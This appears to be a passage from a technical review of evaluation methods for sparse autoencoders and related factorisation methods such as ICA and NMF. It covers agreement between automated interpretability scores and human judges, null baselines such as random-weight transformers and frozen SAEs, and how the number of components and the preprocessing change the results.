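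In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the feature. This takes less compute, but the scorer doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature. SAEBench uses a version of detection, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measures how interpretable SAEs are with SAEBench's score, the share of correct predictions.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. Comparing fuzzing with detection can show what an explanation leaves out. If a feature is active on "return" only in financial news, the explanation "the word 'return'" may score well on fuzzing, but in detection the scorer will wrongly include passages about returning home.

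### Agreement with people

Paulo and Belrose also gave their intruder test to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for the same 56 features that they had judged themselves. Its accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84, or 0.85 if only the order of the features counts. They also compared their own results with three other automated scores:

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
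|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embeddings | 0.48 |

The embedding score embeds passages with a small, fast model and measures whether passages that activate the feature are closer to each other than to other passages. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it does poorly because the small model compares the passages' general content and makes little use of the marks on the active tokens.

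With 56 features, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.90 for the language model and 0.25 to 0.66 for embeddings. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is convincing, but detection and embeddings are too close to rank. The comparison puts fuzzing and detection at a disadvantage because they depend on an explanation and the human task did not.

Features mostly got higher interpretability scores from Paulo and Belrose than from Claude. This is reassuring, because a language model that detected patterns invisible to people would have produced higher scores than theirs. The larger language models' scores agreed somewhat better with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with people's scores (0.77 to 0.84). Part of this difference arises because each language model answered 100 trials per feature and the people far fewer, so the human scores are noisier. But language models may also make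 similar mistakes, so agreement between them can't replace a check against people.

Other checks are smaller or harder to interpret. *From Input to Output* used an automated judge to decide whether interpretations were plausible, and it agreed with one SAE researcher on 38 of 40 features and with another on 37. *C²R* reports that GPT-5-mini matched its human annotators 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. A match rate can be high because most items have the same answer, so it needs to be reported with the match rate a judge would get by always giving that answer.

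### High scores that reveal little about the explanation

An explanation can fit the passages in a test and still fail on new text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new passages meant to activate a feature. Some features with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 were not active on any of the new passages, although in three of the eight examples the way the passages began may be the cause. Other features scored 0.6 or less but were active on at least 80% of their new passages, and these tended to look interpretable to the researchers.

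The way a test is built can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Most activating passages had been cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token, which was therefore marked. In the other passages, the middle token was almost never marked. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Guessing would give 0.5.

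Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the website's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A simpler rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, still scored 0.969.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle mark in the few passages where it conflicted with the right answer. But a high score on these passages is weak evidence for an explanation, because a judge could have earned it without reading one. Chen also tested simulation on ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the positional clue. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations swapped between features, so the explanations contained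 useful information. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the original and new passages had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen found no clear evidence that the shortcut had changed how the features ranked.

### Choosing among SAEs by automated score

Researchers validated NPMI on one kind of topic model and then mistakenly used it to choose among others. Automated interpretability scores could be misused in the same way. Paulo and Belrose's human judgements cover only TopK SAEs on one small language model, so we can't use them to check whether people would notice a difference between a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE with different scores.

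Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined a more basic requirement, which is that a feature should get a similar score when someone repeats the evaluation with different but equally reasonable choices. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. For SAEs on Pythia-160M, they found:

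| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Changing the corpus may reveal real differences, since a feature for programming code will rarely activate on Wikipedia articles. A new random sample of passages from the same corpus should matter much less, but for simulation and detection, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random selections would. These scores are therefore a poor way to pick individual features for further study, at least without several samples.

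Fuzzing scores were sensitive even to the wording of an explanation, although in Paulo and Belrose's test they agreed with people better than detection scores did. The two studies used different SAEs and different versions of the scores, so neither settles whether researchers should prefer fuzzing or detection.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that choices in the evaluation accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% and the SAE design for less than 7%. They conclude that comparisons between designs may be unreliable. This concern applies less to averages than to single features, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of features. However, averaging doesn't remove differences that affect all features at once, such as the choice of corpus. The average simulation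 score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the corpus, so researchers can't compare scores from papers that used different texts.

Which design looks better can also depend on the score used. Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by 0.01 on fuzzing. This resembles the conflict between NPMI scores and human judgements of D-VAE, except that here there are no human judgements with which to check which score is right.

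The parallel with NPMI has limits. A language model reads whole passages, so it can recognise that an unusual combination of words makes sense, and Claude's scores did not exaggerate how interpretable features were to people. Scores from stronger models may do so, because those models could interpret features that most people would not understand. This would repeat NPMI's bias toward esoteric topics.

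Researchers could test this by repeating the 2021 topic-model experiment with SAEs. They would train several designs on the same network, have people and language models judge the same features, and count how often a significant difference between designs in the automated score matched one in the human judgments. With three designs, 50 features each and 15 judges per feature, this would take 2,250 intruder trials, or about 12.5 hours of judging at 20 seconds per trial.

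## Null data and random baselines

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods then in common use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that signals from some places in the fish's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

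A null baseline is the score a method gets on data or components known to contain nothing of interest. A score is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. An interpretability score of 0.87 is impressive if random components score 0.50, but not if they score 0.85.

### Parallel analysis and surrogate data

The psychologist John Horn proposed one of the earliest such comparisons, parallel analysis, in 1965. PCA ranks components by their eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each one accounts for. A common rule was to keep every component with an eigenvalue above one, which is the average when each variable has a variance of one. But pure noise also produces eigenvalues above one. With 50 unrelated variables and 200 observations, the eigenvalues range from about (1 − √(50/200))² = 0.25 to (1 + √(50/200))² = 2.25, and about 22 of the 50 are above one.

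Horn instead generated random datasets with as many variables and observations as the real one. He kept a component only if its eigenvalue was larger than the average eigenvalue of the same rank in the random data. Many later users replace the average with the 95th percentile, which is stricter. A component that passes reflects more correlation than unrelated variables would show, but it can still be an artefact such as mains interference.

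Independent noise is too weak a baseline if neighbouring values in the data are similar for uninteresting reasons, as they are in brain recordings. Surrogate data keep more of the original's properties. To make them, researchers split each channel into frequencies with a Fourier transform, shift the phase of each frequency by a random amount, and transform the result back. Using the same shifts for all channels preserves each channel's spectrum and the correlations between channels.

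The resulting signals are close to Gaussian, so they have little of the non-Gaussian structure that ICA needs. This makes them a good null for ICA, because any strongly non-Gaussian component it returns from them is a product of overfitting.

### Spikes and bumps in ICA

When ICA has too few samples or very noisy data, overfitting typically appears as spike-like signals. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) demonstrates this on artificial signals and MEG recordings.

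The spikes arise because ICA looks for the least Gaussian combination of channels. If a recording has as many channels as time points, some choice of weights can usually produce any signal, including one that is zero except at a single moment. Such a spike is extremely non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about T − 3 for T time points, compared with zero for a Gaussian signal.

With fewer channels, the algorithm can still approximate a spike. If the data are n uncorrelated channels of Gaussian noise with variance one, it can weight each channel by its value at one chosen moment. After rescaling to variance one, the combined signal is about √n at that moment and looks like ordinary noise elsewhere. Over T time points, the large value adds about n²/T to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is roughly n²/T. For 100 channels and 10,000 time points this is about 1, even though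 the data contain no sources.

Real sources become harder to detect as their number grows. Bi (2026) proved that when a mixture gives many sources similar weights, its excess kurtosis shrinks in inverse proportion to their effective number, and that more samples alone cannot prevent this. If 100 sources each have an excess kurtosis of 3, an equal mixture of them has an excess kurtosis of only 0.03. An algorithm that starts its search from such a mixture may find a false spike more easily than a real source.

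The usual remedy is to record longer or to reduce the data to fewer dimensions with PCA before running ICA. Reducing the example from 100 dimensions to 20 lowers n²/T from 1 to 0.04, but PCA may discard weak sources. Sebek, Bortel and Sovka studied short EEG recordings with many channels, in which ICA failed to separate muscle activity from brain activity. They projected each recording into several smaller subspaces and ran ICA on each one.

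Signals dominated by slow fluctuations cause a problem that is harder to fix. If a signal's power is inversely proportional to frequency (a 1/f spectrum), neighbouring samples are similar, so a long recording contains far fewer independent observations than samples. ICA then produces smooth bumps instead of spikes. Särelä and Vigário argue that this cannot be solved within the strict ICA model, and suggest more robust estimation or further modelling of the data. Phase-randomised surrogates keep the 1/f spectrum, so running ICA on them shows what such bumps look like.

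Having too few samples is probably a smaller problem for SAEs. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activation dimensions, and 500 million training tokens are about 94 times the square of that number. But an SAE can still find structure that comes from the text or the network's architecture rather than from what the network learned.

### Transformers with random weights

To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways:

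- They replaced all weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input and output.
- They used the original weights from before training began.

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time it occurred. The main TopK SAEs had 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

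On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Random networks did relatively worse on the smallest model, and the gap narrowed in larger ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. On reconstruction measures, trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than either was to the control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the overall pattern.

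The scores may still be right, because many features of a random network do have a simple meaning. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature was active on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". A random network still gives each word a consistent vector. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of new directions with the same sparse activations. An SAE can therefore recover features of the text from an untrained network.

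Heap and colleagues also found a measure that separates the networks better. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token, and log 4 for one that is equally active on four. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

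Only the trained network had features that were spread over many tokens and still well explained. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the control had the highest entropy and the worst explanations. Entropy and explanation quality together are therefore more informative than the average interpretability score, although a network can also learn a feature for a single word.

### Measures that do separate trained and random networks

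In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with tests that use human labels. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on the tenth layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model was trained. The SAEs on the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing and Spurious Correlation Removal, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. The interpretability test used detection instead of fuzzing, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of Heap and colleagues.

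Classifiers that used the model's activations directly, without an SAE, detected the labelled concepts with 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. The random model's accuracy comes from information in the words themselves that is still readable after they pass through random layers. Comparing the 94% with random guessing would therefore greatly overstate the effect of training.

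The random model did better on one labelled test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, which switches off the features linked to one category and measures whether the classifier for that category loses more accuracy than the others. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into this result, because the random model's classifiers started from a much lower accuracy. They designed their tests to compare SAEs on the same model, and not all of the tests work across models.

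### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If a training step takes it further away, the procedure moves it back.
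- **Frozen encoder:** the vectors that detect each feature are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained the SAEs with 73,728 features on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and with 131,072 features on one layer of Llama-3-8B. The main results are for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features. The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing with a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing.

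Causal editing tests whether one can change a single fact without disturbing others. For example, copying some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

The headline figures come from different baselines, and none of the three matches the ordinary SAE on everything:

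| SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
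| Frozen decoder, random with the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Guessing would score 0.50, so a frozen decoder gets 87% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. Some of the 73,728 features are likely to correlate with almost any concept, and the test picks the best one. The activations also contain real information about the concepts, which even a random projection partly preserves. The frozen decoder's success therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent from the model.

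In the causal-editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.50. Fully frozen decoders score only slightly above 0.50, so the test distinguishes learned directions from random ones on layer 12. On the other two layers, even the ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One failed baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The close scores on those two layers therefore mostly show that the edits rarely worked for any SAE.

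Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds and tested whether ordinary SAEs did better than the frozen ones. The difference was significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The frozen SAEs came surprisingly close, but the nonsignificant comparisons do not show that they matched the ordinary ones, because with three runs each, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

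### Is a soft-frozen decoder random?

The soft-frozen decoder provides the most striking results, but its directions are not really random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose u. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a learned part with a weight of 0.6 is large by comparison.

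Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 directions can reach a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if reaching a feature means matching it exactly. But the random starting direction closest to a given feature will have a similarity of nearly 0.09 with it, and moving that direction as far as the rule allows raises the similarity to about 0.67, just short of the 0.7 that many studies accept as a match.

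The stricter versions in the table suggest that this freedom matters. When directions could not move at all, explained variance was 0.430 and causal editing 0.562. When they could move slightly, keeping a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting points, the scores rose to 0.691 and 0.681. A small learned adjustment accounts for much of the soft-frozen decoder's success, so its scores are weak evidence that random directions would do just as well.

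The baseline is more useful for testing how far an SAE's directions need to move during training. One ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starts, and finished at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may achieve much of their performance through small adjustments of this kind. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs themselves.

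They also consider the objection that features may be meaningful only in groups. When the probing test could use five features, the ordinary SAE scored 0.849 and the best frozen SAE scored 0.797. The gap is larger than with one feature, but most of the performance still doesn't require learned directions.

### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to turn such comparisons into a formal test. One applies the same method to B randomised versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

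p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions do at least as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 versions.

The paper tries this on classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model. On 1,000 film reviews, classifiers on every layer distinguished positive from negative sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already present in the token embeddings.

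A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the map coordinates of places. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings alone. Most of the geographical information therefore came from the embeddings, which the model had also learned, so this baseline tests only what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training mattered at all.

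The test is harder to apply to SAEs because each random version needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one graphics processor, so 20 random versions would take about ten days on one processor. Their three seeds would be far too few, because three random versions cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

### Matching the null to the claim

A null can rule out only explanations that depend on what it keeps. For example, shuffling the explanations between features, as Chen did, keeps the passages and their markings, so it shows whether a score depends on the right explanation. The main nulls differ as follows:

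| Null | What stays the same | What a better score on the real data supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Number of variables and observations | The variables share some variation |
| Surrogate data | Correlations and, for time series, the spectrum | The data have structure beyond correlations |
| Network with random weights | Text and architecture | The result depends on what the network learned |
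| Random layers, trained embeddings | Text, architecture and embeddings | The trained layers add something |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | The trained network's activations | Learning the feature directions helps |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | The trained network's activations | Learning when features are active helps |
| Shuffled labels or explanations | Features and examples | The score depends on the right label or explanation |

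For SAEs, the simplest equivalent of surrogate data is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Heap and colleagues used a similar control in small experiments on word vectors. SAEs reconstructed the real vectors with fewer or weaker activations than the noise, but the difference from noise was smaller than for synthetic data built from sparse features. Passing either kind of input through a random two-layer network made it easier to reconstruct sparsely, so some of the sparsity in a network's activations may come from its architecture.

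Some nulls suit one method but not another. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations. This is a sensible null for the claim that single neurons are meaningful, because it mixes all the neurons. It does little to test an SAE, because rotating the encoder and decoder along with the data leaves the SAE's activations and loss unchanged.

The random-network and frozen-SAE baselines can also be combined by training an ordinary and a frozen SAE on both the trained network and a random one, which would take four SAEs per seed. This would show how much of a score comes from the network's training, how much comes from the SAE's training, and whether learned directions help more on the trained network than on the random one.

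## Changing the number of components and the preprocessing

ICA, NMF, topic models and SAEs all require the user to choose how many components to use. A different number gives different components, often with equally convincing interpretations. Preprocessing can also change the components, because it determines what information the method receives.

### Brain networks at different numbers of components

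Pamilo, Malinen and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Subdivision of Group-ICA Results of fMRI Data Collected during Cinema Viewing*, scanned 15 people while they watched a 15-minute silent film. They ran ICA with 10, 20, 40 and 58 components and looked for three known brain networks. These were the dorsal attention network, the sensorimotor network, and the default-mode network, which is less active when people perform a task. The table shows how many components covered each network:

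| Components extracted | Attention | Default-mode | Sensorimotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 58 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Many of the divisions made sense. With 40 components, the default-mode network separated into a front part, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about oneself, and a back part linked to remembering events. But Pamilo and colleagues picked the components by eye so that together they would resemble the 20-component maps, so the splitting may have been less tidy than it looks. One of the 40 components also combined regions from both of the earlier attention components, so the results don't form a simple tree of splits.

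The components also became less repeatable as their number increased. In Icasso, only one of the 10 components had an average similarity between runs below 0.9. With 20 components, four fell below 0.8, and with 40, nine did. The share below 0.8 was nearly the same at 20 and 40, so most of the measured loss came between 10 and 20. Pamilo and colleagues note that in 2010 Abou-Elseoud and colleagues also reported lower repeatability with more components, and found that some components stop splitting.

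A much larger study suggests that no single number of components is enough. Iraji, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying canonical and replicable multi-scale intrinsic connectivity networks*, used scans of 57,709 people at rest. They split the data into random halves 50 times and ran ICA on each half with eight numbers of components, from 25 to 200. They then selected 105 networks from the most repeatable components, keeping the similarity between any two below 0.8.

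With 25 components, ICA recovered only 11 of the 105 networks at a similarity of at least 0.8, but 25 components can't cover 105 networks. The result for 175 components is more informative, because ICA recovered only 58 networks even though there was room for all 105. Some networks appeared at every number of components tested and others at only one.

Iraji and colleagues also found all 105 networks in another 42,808 people, whose scans had failed their quality checks. But they searched all eight sets of components for matches, and the best match among 900 candidates tends to be closer than the best among 175. The number of networks also depends on the similarity threshold, and two versions of one network count as separate if they differ enough, so 105 isn't a count of the brain's natural networks.

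### Reducing the data before ICA

fMRI researchers usually set the number of components by first reducing the data to that many dimensions with PCA. Pamilo and colleagues suspect that this step may have removed the sensorimotor network from their 10-component result. EEG researchers often use PCA too, keeping enough dimensions to retain a fixed share of the variance.

Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018), in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by Principal Component Analysis*, tested this practice on the recordings of 14 people that Artoni had used to study ICA's reliability. One of their measures was how many people had a component for frontal midline theta, a rhythm that the memory task was expected to produce:

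| Variance kept | Dimensions left (median) | People with a frontal theta component |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 8 | 5 |
| 99% | 21 | 6 |
| 100% | 71 | 11 |

Keeping 95% of the variance also reduced the average number of components that resembled a single current dipole from 30 to 10, and the median quality index from 90% to 76%. The drop in dipole-like components is weaker evidence of harm than the loss of the theta rhythm in more than half of the people who had it. With about eight dimensions left, ICA can return only about eight components, and the few that remained fitted a dipole at least as well as before.

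Artoni and colleagues suggest that stability fell because PCA selected slightly different dimensions in each bootstrap sample, which added variation between runs. This may explain why the result differs from that of Pamilo and colleagues, who found smaller numbers of components more repeatable.

The main problem is that principal components must be at right angles to each other, while the scalp patterns of brain sources generally are not. Each principal component therefore contains parts of many sources. Discarding the weakest components removes some of each of these sources rather than the weakest sources, so ICA has about as many sources to separate as before but fewer dimensions in which to separate them. One person's component for the mu rhythm, which comes from the brain's motor areas, accounted for over 6% of the variance but appeared only when Artoni and colleagues kept 99% of the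 variance instead of 95%.

Whether this matters depends on what the researcher is using ICA for. *Impact of reduced-dimensionality independent components analysis on event-related potential measurements* (2023) examined its most common use in EEG, removing artefacts such as blinks. In recordings of 43 people, using PCA to keep 90% of the variance changed the average size of early brain responses to sounds, but PCA did not increase the measurement error. The error rose only when the researchers used 64 of the 128 electrodes. They conclude that PCA is justifiable if used cautiously. Artoni and colleagues had suggested using fewer channels as a possible alternative to PCA for very short recordings, but the higher error with 64 electrodes is a reason to test that alternative too.

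PCA also remains a remedy for the false spikes that ICA produces from too few samples, so a researcher with a short recording has to weigh the risk of false spikes against the risk of discarding useful low-variance directions. SAE researchers usually avoid this trade-off by training on all of a layer's dimensions. But an SAE's reconstruction loss still gives little weight to low-variance directions, and the EEG results show that these can be necessary for separating large components.

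### Choosing a rank for NMF

NMF users often plot a stability score against the number of components, called the rank, and choose the last rank before stability drops. They may also plot the reconstruction error and look for the point where adding components stops reducing it much. Either curve can be ambiguous. In Brunet and colleagues' analysis of childhood brain tumours, a user who stopped at the first drop in stability would have chosen three components and missed the stable grouping with five.

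Cancer researchers face this choice when they use NMF to find mutational signatures, the characteristic patterns of DNA changes that processes such as smoking or ultraviolet light leave in tumours. The data are counts of 96 types of single-letter change, defined by the change and the letters on either side. If the rank is too low, two processes that usually affect the same tumours merge into one signature, and if it is too high, one process splits into several.

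COSMIC, the standard public catalogue of mutational signatures, once listed one signature for ultraviolet light and now lists four. The four may reflect different kinds of damage, but they often occur in the same skin tumours. Even if all four are stable, they could be four processes or four parts of one, and researchers need evidence from outside the factorisation to tell which. Splitting components more finely can also make them less useful to a reader, as Chang and colleagues suggested when they tested models with larger numbers of topics.

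### Feature splitting and absorption

When Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with larger dictionaries, some features divided into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as occurring when the inputs that activate the specific features together cover those that activate the broad feature and hardly overlap with each other.

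A split is a problem if the user needs the broad feature and the larger SAE no longer has one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. The network itself might use the general category.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a unit vector s, and what is specific to the word "snake" by a unit vector n orthogonal to s. The activation at "snake" is then s + n. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this with two activations of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2λ.

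Now suppose that the "snake" feature instead points along s + n, scaled to length one. A single activation of √2 then reconstructs the input perfectly, at a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to favour this solution, in which the "starts with S" feature is active on "stone" and "silver" but not on "snake". The effect is similar in a TopK SAE, because the saved activation can represent something else.

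Karvonen and colleagues describe how such a feature might be active on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. The words on which it is active all fit the label, so a person who looks only at those will not notice the ones it misses. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues introduced a test for absorption that uses first letters because the right answer is known. The test looks for words on which a letter's main features fail while other features compensate. Karvonen and colleagues extended it to cases where the main feature is only weakened or where several features compensate together.

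The incentive for absorption comes from the training objective, so more data will not necessarily remove it. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Tang and colleagues derived mechanisms relevant to absorption from a mathematical analysis of SAE losses, although this doesn't prove that every trained SAE has the problem. Reconstruction quality can't identify the right dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature each, yet explain nothing.

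### Missing features and composite features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical list of features. Such a list would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature could be split into simpler ones.

Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting features from a larger SAE into it. If an inserted feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and gets worse. Testing every combination would take too long, so in the GPT-2 experiments a feature counted as new if no feature in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of at least 0.7.

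Leask and colleagues compared an SAE of 768 features with one of 1,536 and found that 657 of the larger SAE's features were new. One new feature was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.589 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.293 higher. They repeated the comparison with larger SAEs, and adding the new features improved reconstruction on average each time.

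This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but some of the new features may not be due to the difference in size. Two SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds also have many features without a match above 0.7. Stitching features between two such SAEs would show how many new features to expect from a change of seed alone.

Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller ones, so they could not have come from simple splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent all nine combinations with six features, two of which are active on each input. A larger SAE can have a separate feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active on each input. The sparsity penalty favours these combined features even if the network represents colour and shape independently.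 The 40-component brain map that combined parts of two attention networks is also an exception to simple splitting, but the cause was probably different because standard ICA has no sparsity penalty.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

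The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the shared structure is real. Using descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five in 73% of cases, but this test was easier to pass because the other four features were random. A description that mentioned only science would be enough to distinguish Einstein from rugby, but not from Isaac Newton.

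The conclusion that large SAEs' features are not atomic also depends partly on how one defines "atomic". A direction that can be built from others may still be a single unit in the network's computation. For example, GPT-2 could represent Einstein with a direction close to those of other scientists and still use that direction on its own. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their results do show that a larger dictionary isn't simply more accurate, because increasing its size can add composite features along with missing information.

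### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the data from smaller portions of their dictionary, are one response to this problem. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the loss is roughly

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

where the sum covers the chosen sizes. In the earlier example, suppose that a small dictionary includes "starts with S" but not "snake". If the feature is inactive on "snake", the error is ‖s + n‖² = 2. If it is active, only n is missing and the error is 1. The extra terms in the loss therefore penalise the gap that ordinary training favours.

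Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures, including absorption, sparse probing and causal editing, although their reconstruction was slightly worse. Their advantage grew with dictionary size, as expected if larger dictionaries cause more absorption. The absorption result is the most relevant here, but it comes from first-letter features, and other hierarchies may behave differently. Another of the five measures, Spurious Correlation Removal, is weak evidence for Matryoshka SAEs because Chanin found that it can rank a perfect SAE below trained ones.

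Nesting also doesn't seem to make the features more reproducible, since agreement between seeds was low in Song and colleagues' comparison. The user still has to choose a size for each nested dictionary, rather than a single size.

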